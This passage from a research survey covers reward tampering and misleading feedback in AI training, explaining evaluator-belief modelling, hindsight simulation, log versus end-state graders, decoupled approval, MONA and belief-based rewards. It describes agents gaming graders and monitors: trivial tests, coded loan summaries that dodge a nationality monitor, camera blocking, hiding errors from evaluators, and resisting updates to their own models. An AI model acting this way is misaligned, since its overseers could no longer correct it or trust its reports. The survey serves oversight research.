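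In another example, knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough. The agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then install NumPy, a Python package worth 5 more. With default settings, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means success values that log at 5.5 points. Ordinary training then produces an agent that skips NumPy.

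Failed installations do appear in this log. From the feedback on these and other unambiguous runs, the designer can work out that stopping after Python gives a return of 1. The silent success must then have a return of 6, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. This calculation relies on every return being a sum of rewards for single states. With a more flexible reward model that could give any value to any history, the designer could not work out the value of stopping from the other runs, and the ambiguity would come back.

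Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples. Training that took the evaluator's true beliefs into account found the optimal policy in three of them, and ordinary training found it in none. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA versions, and the authors attribute their success in one of them to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return, but only if there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, an agent trained on a return function that fits the feedback can do even worse than one that maximises J_obs.

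### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped the ball, since real people don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. The true return of a history is the sum of the amounts of each feature it contains, weighted by how much the evaluator values that feature. The evaluator's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the amounts the evaluator believes are present. This model also covers people who see everything but can't judge it, such as a reader who misses the error in a long proof.

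For the simulated hand, we can use two features, "in front of the ball" and "holding the ball". Suppose that when evaluators see a video from the front, they always believe both features are present and give 1 point. This shows only that the values of the two features add up to 1. If a video from the side shows that the hand is only in front of the ball, and evaluators give it 0, then being in front is worth 0 and holding the ball is worth 1. The designer can then use these values to correct the feedback on any video in which the hand is only in front of the ball.

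Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the true return if the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features evaluators believe the history has when they see various observations. In the example, the side view makes the missing weighted sum possible.

The designer still needs to know what the hand was really doing in each video, and which features the evaluators have in mind. Lang and Forré relax the second requirement. An approximate model of the evaluator is good enough if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every return function and feedback that the exact model could. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, which a simple linear map might translate into human concepts. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave experiments to later work.

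### Feedback after the consequences

A designer can wait to collect feedback until the evaluator knows more, instead of modelling the evaluator's mistaken belief. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that give advice, where the value of the advice depends on what the user does next. A customer may be pleased to hear that a television has 8K resolution and find out only at home that it doesn't. If the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation, the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, which the chatbot can influence.

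In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead if it is independent of the chatbot's words, which designers can arrange by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues simulated a shop where the chatbot could see the products' features but the customer couldn't. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as both the evaluator and the simulator. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the ratings rose but the customer's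 true score fell below zero. Both rose when it trained on ratings given with hindsight.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and was almost unchanged at 3.71 for the second. The true score was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

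This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when the consequence is easy to simulate and state in a sentence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that asking a simulator a simple question may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes. Hindsight also can't help with a harm that never becomes visible or that the simulator leaves out. A later section covers the opposite approach, approval of single actions, in which people judge an action before its results are known.

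### Graders that see the action log and graders that see the end result

Companies increasingly use language models to judge agents that work on computers. A grader can read the agent's log of actions, inspect the files and settings it left behind, or both. Some graders also read the agent's written reasoning, which a later section discusses. *Rewarding the whole history* would suggest that the log is essential, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes this argument for research agents. An agent that edits its grading program to keep only its best result can end up with the same score as an honest one, so a grader can't tell from the score alone how the agent got it.

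The log has gaps of its own, though. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared graders that used the same language model and the same definition of harm. One read the log and the agent's final message. The other could inspect the computer afterwards but never saw the log. There were 127 cases of real harm on which both gave a verdict:

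- Both graders caught 66.
- Only the grader that inspected the computer caught 33.
- Only the grader that read the log caught 10.
- Neither caught 18.

The log grader caught 60 per cent of the harms, the end-state grader 78 per cent, and the two together 86 per cent. Setia and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a presentation to a group, as instructed. The log looks harmless, but the group's membership list includes an address outside the company. The log was more useful than the end state when an agent obeyed a malicious instruction without leaving any visible change.

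Results varied greatly between environments. In web browser tasks, the log grader caught 23 per cent of the harms and the end-state grader, which inspects the computer, caught 95 per cent. In a set of general computer tasks, the log grader caught 67 per cent and the end-state grader 64 per cent. On 86 harmless runs of those general tasks, the end-state grader raised 14 false alarms and the log grader raised 6.

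A single grader with both the log and access to the computer missed more harms than the grader that only inspected the computer. It seems to have relied on the log, since it used its tools about half as often on the general tasks. An ideal grader could ignore extra information that didn't help, but a language model may stop checking once it has read a plausible account.

Other comparisons give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that checked the final state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that read the log of the agent's actions and reasoning agreed on 95. The two graders also used different methods, so the gap can't be attributed to the log alone. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test of whether a language model could tell from the log, the task and the outcome if an agent had cheated. The model was right only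 36.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Grading from a log can work well if the grader has a list of what to look for. The grader in *Gaia2* (2026) compares the actions that changed the environment with a short reference list. It lets the agent read anything and complete independent steps in any order. On 450 labelled runs, its agreement with the labels was 0.98. But someone has to write a reference solution for every task.

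Designers often shorten long logs because they take a lot of work to read. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven language models grade the same agent runs from full and abridged logs. When a summary action replaced several detailed ones, the models lost 31 per cent of the verdicts they had got right on the full log. They lost about the same share when the log omitted a second agent's work, and 20 per cent when it left out earlier history. In these cases, the models gave either a wrong verdict or no usable verdict. Restoring the missing details recovered 85.5 per cent of the lost verdicts.

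All of these figures describe how well graders judge finished runs. An agent trained on a grader's verdicts would have a reason to seek out the cases the grader gets wrong, so the grader's error rate could be much higher in training.

### Changing what the evaluator believes

Whenever a person's judgement determines the reward, the causal diagram contains the path

action → evaluator's belief → feedback → reward.

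Gaining the evaluator's trust can therefore become an instrumental goal for the agent. In the version of the CUDA example where the installation succeeds half the time, suppose the evaluator starts with p_H = 0.9. The agent's best J_obs is then 3.5, which it gets by logging errors. If it could persuade the evaluator to lower p_H to 0.5, it could hide its errors and get 4.5. Reassuring the evaluator would gain the agent 1 point per episode, even though it makes the user worse off.

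Lang and colleagues' model leaves this out because its evaluator always interprets a given log the same way. It also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can't report false results. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's money and assures them that their investments are growing when they aren't. In such a case, the agent could make out of date a model of the evaluator's beliefs that designers had fitted before training.

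Some evidence suggests that evaluators can be misled in this way. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. Setia and colleagues tested whether words could sway a language model grader. They kept the agent's harmful commands and the resulting files the same, and varied only the framing of the task and the report that the task asked for. More elaborate reports from the agent made little difference. When the task also described the action as authorised, the log grader caught the harmful action in only one of six runs, down from four, while the end-state grader caught it in all six runs every time. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

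Designers can reduce how much an agent's words affect its reward while still having people judge it. An end-state grader never reads the agent's account of its work. Hindsight simulation keeps the chatbot's claims out of the simulated outcome, but the evaluator still remembers the conversation and may rate a charming chatbot too highly.

Designers can also use each round of feedback only to train a new agent from scratch. An agent that changed an evaluator's mind would then gain nothing from the evaluator's later ratings, so it would have no reason to win trust now and exploit it in the next round. But the new agent still learns from a reward model fitted to those ratings, so if evaluators rated a misleading clip highly, the new agent will learn to produce more clips like it.

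## Approving actions instead of paying for observed results

Hindsight simulation delays the rating until the evaluator has seen the consequences. An overseer can instead score each action before anyone knows the result, based on how good the action looks. This score is called approval.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has to propose each movement to its owner, who scores the proposal from 0 to 1. Driving to the dusty corner gets 0.9, and pulling a napkin over the lens gets 0. If the robot covers its lens anyway, the next frame looks spotless, but the robot gets no points for the frame.

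An agent rewarded for outcomes has to discover for itself which actions lead to them. When the reward is approval, the overseer does part of this planning, because the score has to reflect the action's likely long-term effects. Approval is still a behaviour-only reward, because the overseer may listen to the agent's explanation but scores the proposed action. The rewards for thoughts in later sections depend instead on the agent's beliefs, activations or written reasoning.

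An agent could exploit this scheme by corrupting the score before it reaches the learning algorithm, or by acting now to gain undeserved approval later. Decoupled approval addresses the first problem, and a later method called MONA addresses the second.

### Asking about one action while taking another

People rarely have time to score every action before the agent takes it. If the score arrives afterwards, the action may already have changed it. For example, if a robot presses a button that adds 10 to its score, it receives the owner's score for pressing the button plus 10.

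Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. In each state s, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one of them, a, and asks the overseer about the other, the query k. The overseer's approval is δ(s, k), which is higher for actions the overseer prefers. The agent receives a possibly corrupted score, d̃, and updates its policy as follows:

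θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α d̃ ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s).

θ stands for the parameters of the policy π_θ, and α sets the size of the update. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes k more likely. A high score therefore reinforces the action the agent asked about, regardless of which action it took. The update doesn't include later scores, because approval is already supposed to account for the future.

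The safety argument assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query:

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_{s′},

where s′ is the state after the agent has taken action a. The added amount c_{s′} can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked about.

Suppose the owner's approval is 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing the button, and the robot currently chooses each half the time. Without decoupling, cleaning scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so training reinforces pressing. With decoupling, a query about cleaning scores 1 or 11, depending on which action the robot took, and averages 6. A query about pressing scores 0 or 10 and averages 5. This preserves the 1-point difference in approval, so on average training makes cleaning more likely.

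The general proof takes one line. Because a and k are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] × E[∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)].

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so any increase for some actions means an equal decrease for others. This leaves the update the agent would have received without corruption.

Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 points only to queries about pressing it. If the robot presses with probability p, queries about pressing score 10p on average, and queries about cleaning score 1. Training then reinforces pressing if p is above 0.1, but a robot that starts below that will press less and less often. Uesato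 and colleagues suspect that the rarity of such actions may protect decoupled agents in practice, but leave the question to later work. No method can learn from a score that the agent has made constant.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent can tamper with its own feedback. REALab stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, *REALab*, 2020). Moving one block corrupts the next value, and moving the other corrupts all later values.

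In the main task, the agent gets 1 point for each small apple it collects in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor that opens a door to a large apple. The large apple is worth 10 points but ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. It did not specifically penalise tampering. The table compares agents trained with the policy update above and agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action.

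| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy update | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy update | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

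Approval and one-step optimisation produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. The plain approval agents collected apples and tampered only when their route took them past a block, because they had no incentive to seek blocks out. With the policy update, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

The tampering detector did worse. It caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

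These results support the argument about incentives, but they don't show that the method is practical. The agents needed roughly 100 million steps of experience, and the simulated overseer already knew how to do the task. A human overseer would also have to imagine the effects of actions that the agent never took, which may be harder than judging the ones it took.

### Optimising only the present step

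The plain approval agents in REALab did not go looking for blocks, because anything they might gain later did not count towards their current action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turned this into a training method for language models and other agents. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work, such as covering a lens and then parking in front of it.

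Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. MONA instead chooses the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

The term r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. To train a neural network this way, designers collect multi-step runs as usual, cut them into one-step episodes and add the approval r^A to each step's reward. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step.

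Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove the effect on incentives. The agent's current action still affects later states, but later rewards no longer count for that action. No path in the diagram leads from the action through a later state to a reward that counts, so the agent has no incentive to control later states. It still has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval itself, for example by making the overseer overrate the proposed action.

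### The camera and the two boxes

Camera Dropbox, one of the MONA experiments, involves input tampering. On a 4 × 4 grid, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole along the bottom row, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The intended reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box.

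The experimenters computed the best policy for the intended reward and used each state's value under that policy as the approval. Suppose an honest agent is four steps from finishing, so it can earn 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 points. If blocking the camera and dropping both boxes takes 14 steps, an ordinary agent will prefer to do that, because it earns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86 points.

A MONA agent compares only the possible next steps. A step towards the honest finish carries a penalty of 0.01 and leads to a state worth 0.97, for a total of 0.96. Suppose that pushing a box towards the camera's line of sight would leave the honest finish six steps away. That step carries the same penalty but leads to a state worth only 0.94, so its total is 0.93. The calculation does not include the second box, and the overseer does not need to know that the camera can be blocked.

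Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised while keeping the same approval. The agent blocked the camera when it had a long horizon, but not when its horizon was one step. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without tampering. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

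They also trained neural networks in the same grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their published data. The ordinary agent exploited the blocked camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent exploited it in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath confirmed the published numbers but did not retrain the agents, so this is not an independent replication.

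Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because the agent never discovered the trick of blocking the camera. They started MONA training from a policy that always blocked it, and the agent unlearned the trick and pushed in a single box. The change in incentives was therefore enough to remove behaviour the agent had already found.

### Trivial tests and coded loan summaries

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two-step episodes. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards at each step, but ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

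In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A second language model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, its test was a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary agent did on its own, but higher on separate tests that neither agent saw.

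The experimenters had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because without that instruction it was already too good at these problems for training to make a difference. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what the model explored and learned, so we can't infer much from the result about how often such cheating would arise in normal training.

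In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, income and expenses predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality (Welsh or English) predicted it every time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

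The MONA agent reached about this score. The ordinary agent scored higher while hardly ever triggering the monitor, because it had learned to write more favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and to use the tone of the summaries when it made the decision. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

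These experiments also show that scoring individual steps, as developers sometimes do for mathematical reasoning, is not enough to prevent exploits if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The ordinary agents also received such scores but still learned the exploits.

### How far the overseer can see

A MONA agent learns a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

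They reply that an agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval equals the value of each resulting state under some expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert in every state. It can compare all its possible actions and pick the one that leaves the expert in the best position, while the expert might have picked a worse one. If the approval reflects the best possible policy, the MONA agent is optimal too. Overseers can also judge many plans they couldn't have come up with, and designers can give them more help, such as a research team or a prediction market.

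This approach depends on approval that ranks actions correctly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses when rewards for individual steps lead an agent to the best final outcome. If the step rewards add up to more for a worse action than for the best one, the agent ends up with a worse outcome, and a tie can have the same effect. A score based only on the latest record can also leave out earlier evidence that changes an action's value.

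Heath tested approval supplied by a trained model. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to the camera exploit, and the reward was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run also used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it doesn't establish that learned approval is safe or that it must perform this poorly.

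Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of performance, and for current systems they recommend more monitoring rather than MONA. They expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents improve, and compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. An ordinary agent penalised for sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent would gain nothing from compressing the code unless that made the action look better to the overseer.

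The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models has since weakened the case for waiting, but there is still no published evidence that MONA works on agents that take hundreds of steps.

### Exploits that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that are rewarded immediately. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, with no planning in the first step. Similarly, a chatbot can win approval in the same turn by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

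Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can usually detect such exploits more easily than plans spread over many steps. Designers should therefore make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in it. This may be hard with very capable agents. For example, if a single action can start a program that runs for an hour, the overseer has to judge the whole hour's work in advance.

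Designers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. This usually improves performance but also allows longer exploits. In a version of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, designers could safely use a longer horizon than when one box was enough. But designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. An agent might complete the first half of an exploit because that half happens to earn approval, and then find the second half within its horizon. A language model may also have goals that this training did not reward. A later section covers the dispute over whether short-sighted training can prevent scheming.

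### When approval depends on results

An overseer who is unsure about an action may want to try it out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which made the loan decision and did no further learning. They used the result in place of the overseer's judgement of the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but the exploit returned because the agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to use nationality.

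How much of the original incentive returns depends on how the overseer uses results. One of the safest options is to predict what would happen if the overseer finished the task, but this rewards only actions that the overseer could use. Predicting how useful an action would be if the agent carried on is less restrictive, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, the agent may be rewarded for nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing an exploit. If the agent finishes it in the simulator, the agent can be rewarded for any exploit that works there. If the overseer waits for the real result and uses it to compute the approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent is again rewarded for covering the lens.

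Farquhar and colleagues disagree directly with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues. Hindsight made the chatbot more honest because the misleading claim and the reward for it came in the same conversation. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of results and use other methods against such single-step exploits, since an agent acting over many steps could learn to arrange the results the evaluator sees.

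## Rewarding what the agent believes

An overseer who approves actions in advance has to predict the results of each action, and the agent often knows more about these than the overseer. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that has just put a white sticker on its own lens can expect white frames whatever the floor looks like. A belief-based reward uses this knowledge by rewarding the robot according to how clean it believes the floor is, so the latest frame matters only if it changes that belief.

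Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the floor is clean. Its camera shows a clean frame for 90 per cent of clean floors and for 10 per cent of dirty ones. If the robot now sees a clean frame, Bayes' rule raises its belief to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

With the sticker on the lens, every frame looks clean, so a clean frame is equally likely for both kinds of floor. The belief stays at 0.2, so the sticker does not increase a reward equal to the belief.

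Looking at the floor without cleaning it doesn't raise the robot's expected reward either. The robot expects a 26 per cent chance of a clean frame, which would raise its belief to 69 per cent, and a 74 per cent chance of a dirty frame, which would lower it to about 3 per cent, so the average is still 20 per cent. To expect a higher reward, the robot has to do something that makes a clean floor more likely according to its own model.

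### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard proposed this approach in 2012 to deal with the delusion box, the device that lets an agent program its own observations. His agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h. The model has internal states that the agent may not observe, such as the dust behind the sofa. The agent then computes its utility from the model:

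u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all sequences z of internal states.

Here u_q(h, z) is the utility of the history if the hidden states were z. The formula has the same form as the history-based utility Ũ, which averages over everything that could underlie a history. But Ũ requires a designer who knows the true probabilities, while Hibbard's agent learns them.

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cares about his dogs even when they are out of sight, and uses his mental model of the house to judge how they are. When he watches a film, the pictures change his model of a fictional world but not his model of the real one.

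The agent's actions have to be part of the history. The robot's belief stayed at 0.2 only because it knew it had put the sticker on the lens. If a child had put the sticker there unnoticed, the robot would have raised its belief to 0.69 and received an undeserved reward.

### A delusion box that doesn't pay

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent in effect guesses at each step whether a light will be on or off at the next step. It gets a utility of 1 if the light matches its guess. The light keeps its setting for four steps, and then a random draw decides the next setting. The agent can watch the light, or it can use a delusion box to make its observation show whatever it likes.

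An agent that watches the light is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps using the box can't see the light and averages 0.5. If the utility had depended on the observation instead, the agent could have made the box display its own guess and scored 1 every time.

In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable that it never observes directly. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), the agent is right 99 per cent of the time if it keeps watching the related variables and 50 per cent of the time if it uses the box. Even one step with the box makes its estimates slightly worse, because the hidden pattern has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step.

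Hibbard concludes that agents with model-based utilities avoid the box because they need precise estimates of the world. But a more precise estimate helps only if the agent can act on it. A robot that has finished cleaning and has no decisions left gains nothing from either a clear lens or a sticker. Hibbard accepts a similar exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. He considers this exception unimportant in practice because the real universe is random. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

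### Belief states and a change of code

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's proposal into a reward function. A planning agent has a predictive model, which gives the probability of future observations under a policy π. Instead of working from the whole history each time, the model can use a summary of it, the belief state B_t, provided that the summary leads to the same predictions:

P(future observations | O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t, π) = P(future observations | B_t, π).

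B_t might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal activity of a neural network with a memory. The belief-based reward is then

R_t = R(B_t).

This creates a problem that a reward on observations doesn't have. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's belief state is a pair of probabilities, first that the floor is clean and then that it is dirty. The reward is the first number, so (0.9, 0.1) gets 0.9. After an update, the predictive model stores the same two probabilities in the opposite order. Its predictions are as good as before, but the same belief is now stored as (0.1, 0.9) and gets 0.1. The reward function hasn't changed, but it now gives more reward when the floor is probably dirty.

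A change of this kind could come from further training or from the agent's own tampering. Either way, it makes the agent time-inconsistent, meaning its later actions work against its earlier plans. Changing a reward function can have the same effect. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, an agent might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

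### Agents that plan for the change and agents that ignore it

Suppose the robot can clean the floor and keep it clean for ten more steps, with a belief of 0.9 at each step that the floor is clean. It also knows that an upcoming update will reverse the two numbers. If it takes into account how the update will change its behaviour, it predicts that it will then make the floor dirty. Under its current model, the chance of a clean floor would then be 0.1 per step. Allowing the update is therefore worth 1 point and blocking it is worth 9.

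Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 8) that a belief-based agent that accounts for time-inconsistency may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. In the causal diagram, the agent's action affects its next predictive model, which affects its next action, which in turn affects a later belief state and its reward. The agent could also accept the update if someone rewrote the reward function to match the new code. It would have reason to arrange this only if it also planned for changes to its reward function.

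An agent can instead plan as if it would use its current model to choose all its later actions. The robot then expects 9 points with or without the update, so it has no reason to block the update. Claim 9 is that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model.

Both claims assume the following:

- The reward function stays fixed.
- The predictive model is private, which means that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions.

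Claim 9 also assumes that the agent ignores any information that future versions of its model might give it about the world. Otherwise the robot might want an update because the new model would reveal where the dust is. The privacy assumption could fail if the owner checked the robot's map on a phone and locked the robot away whenever the map looked wrong, because the robot would then have a reason to change the map. The whole analysis also assumes that time runs in discrete steps, that actions and observations pass through well-defined channels, and that the intended task doesn't change.

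Claim 9 covers only the agent's incentives before the update, so it doesn't protect the owner from what happens afterwards. The robot allows the update, and the fixed reward function then rewards the robot for spreading dirt. The designer could avoid this by retraining the reward function whenever the predictive model changes, which the 2019 version of the paper suggests doing with continuing human feedback. But then the reward function is no longer fixed, and it needs the protections against reward function tampering described earlier.

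Ignoring changes also makes an agent careless about them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it found that self-modification is harmless if the agent judges the future by its current utility function, but that an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may be indifferent to it. Similarly, a robot that ignored changes to its predictive model might overwrite the model to free memory.

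Hibbard describes the same conflict in his own design. The agent should keep improving its model, and its utility function with it, but an agent that maximises its current, approximate utility might try to remove these updates from its own program. He writes the utility as u(h_m, h) to separate the two roles of the history: h_m is the history from which the agent learned its model, and h is the history it is evaluating. As a first remedy, he proposes an initial stage in which the agent learns a model but takes no actions.

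### What the belief state has to contain

A belief-based reward can prevent input tampering only if the belief state contains the facts that matter for the task. A predictive model is trained to predict observations, so training encourages it to track those facts only if they could affect later observations. If dust under a wardrobe never appears in a frame, the model can predict perfectly without representing it.

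The rocks-and-diamonds grid meets this condition. The agent starts with a clear view of where the diamond is. If it tapes fake diamonds over its view, it can remove them all by trying to add a fifth. To predict what the camera will show after that, the model has to store the real diamond's location. A reward for each diamond the agent believes is in the goal area would then give the tampering agent 0 points over 100 steps, while the honest agent would still get 98. Tampering earned 344 when the reward was based on the latest observation.

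The result would be less certain if the tape were permanent. After the agent had covered all four visible tiles, every future frame would show four diamonds. A model could then discard information about the real diamond without making any wrong predictions. Its belief state might no longer show whether the goal area was empty, in which case the reward function could not recover that information.

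Sometimes the history doesn't contain enough information. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer can encourage the agent to find out more by rewarding it only when its belief state makes it clear that the task is done. For example, the vacuum cleaner might get 1 point only when its belief that the floor is clean reaches 95 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, one clean frame raises it to only 69 per cent. A second clean frame raises it to just over 95 per cent if the camera's errors are independent. The robot therefore has a reason to look twice and no reason to cover its lens. This only works if some sequence of actions can reveal whether the task is done.

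### Reading the belief correctly

The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it interprets some belief states incorrectly, the agent can also game the reward by getting into those states. Everitt and colleagues argue that the beliefs are at least readable in principle, because states of the world and belief states have a stable relation when the agent doesn't tamper with its model. But further training can change that relation, as in the example of the reversed numbers.

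A designer could easily reward the wrong part of an agent's belief. Suppose the agent's belief state in the grid includes the number of diamonds really in the goal area and the number the camera shows there. An honest agent that has delivered the diamond has the belief state (1, 1), and a tampering agent has (0, 4). If the designer trains the reward function only on honest runs, a function that rewards either number will fit the data perfectly. If it rewards the second number, it rewards tampering just as an observation-based reward would, although the agent knows that the goal area is empty.

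Getting a model to reveal what it knows is a general problem that researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". It is difficult for a belief-based reward because the two readings differ only when the observations are misleading, and people find those cases the hardest to label correctly. In the grid, the designer can tape the lens on purpose, note that the goal area is empty and add the example to the training data. With a more capable agent, the designer may not know all the ways the observations could mislead.

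A real belief state may not keep the two numbers separate. The 2019 version of the paper warns that an agent is likely to represent its sensors along with the rest of the world, perhaps with no clear boundary between them. People may also be unable to interpret the representation, and it may change as the agent learns.

Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification, such as a text description or some pictures, and let an algorithm find the matching part of the agent's learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps exploring until it finds a match. It may also match several things. The match is unambiguous in his simple examples, but he doesn't explain how to do the matching in general. A correct match also doesn't help if the agent's belief is false.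 Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

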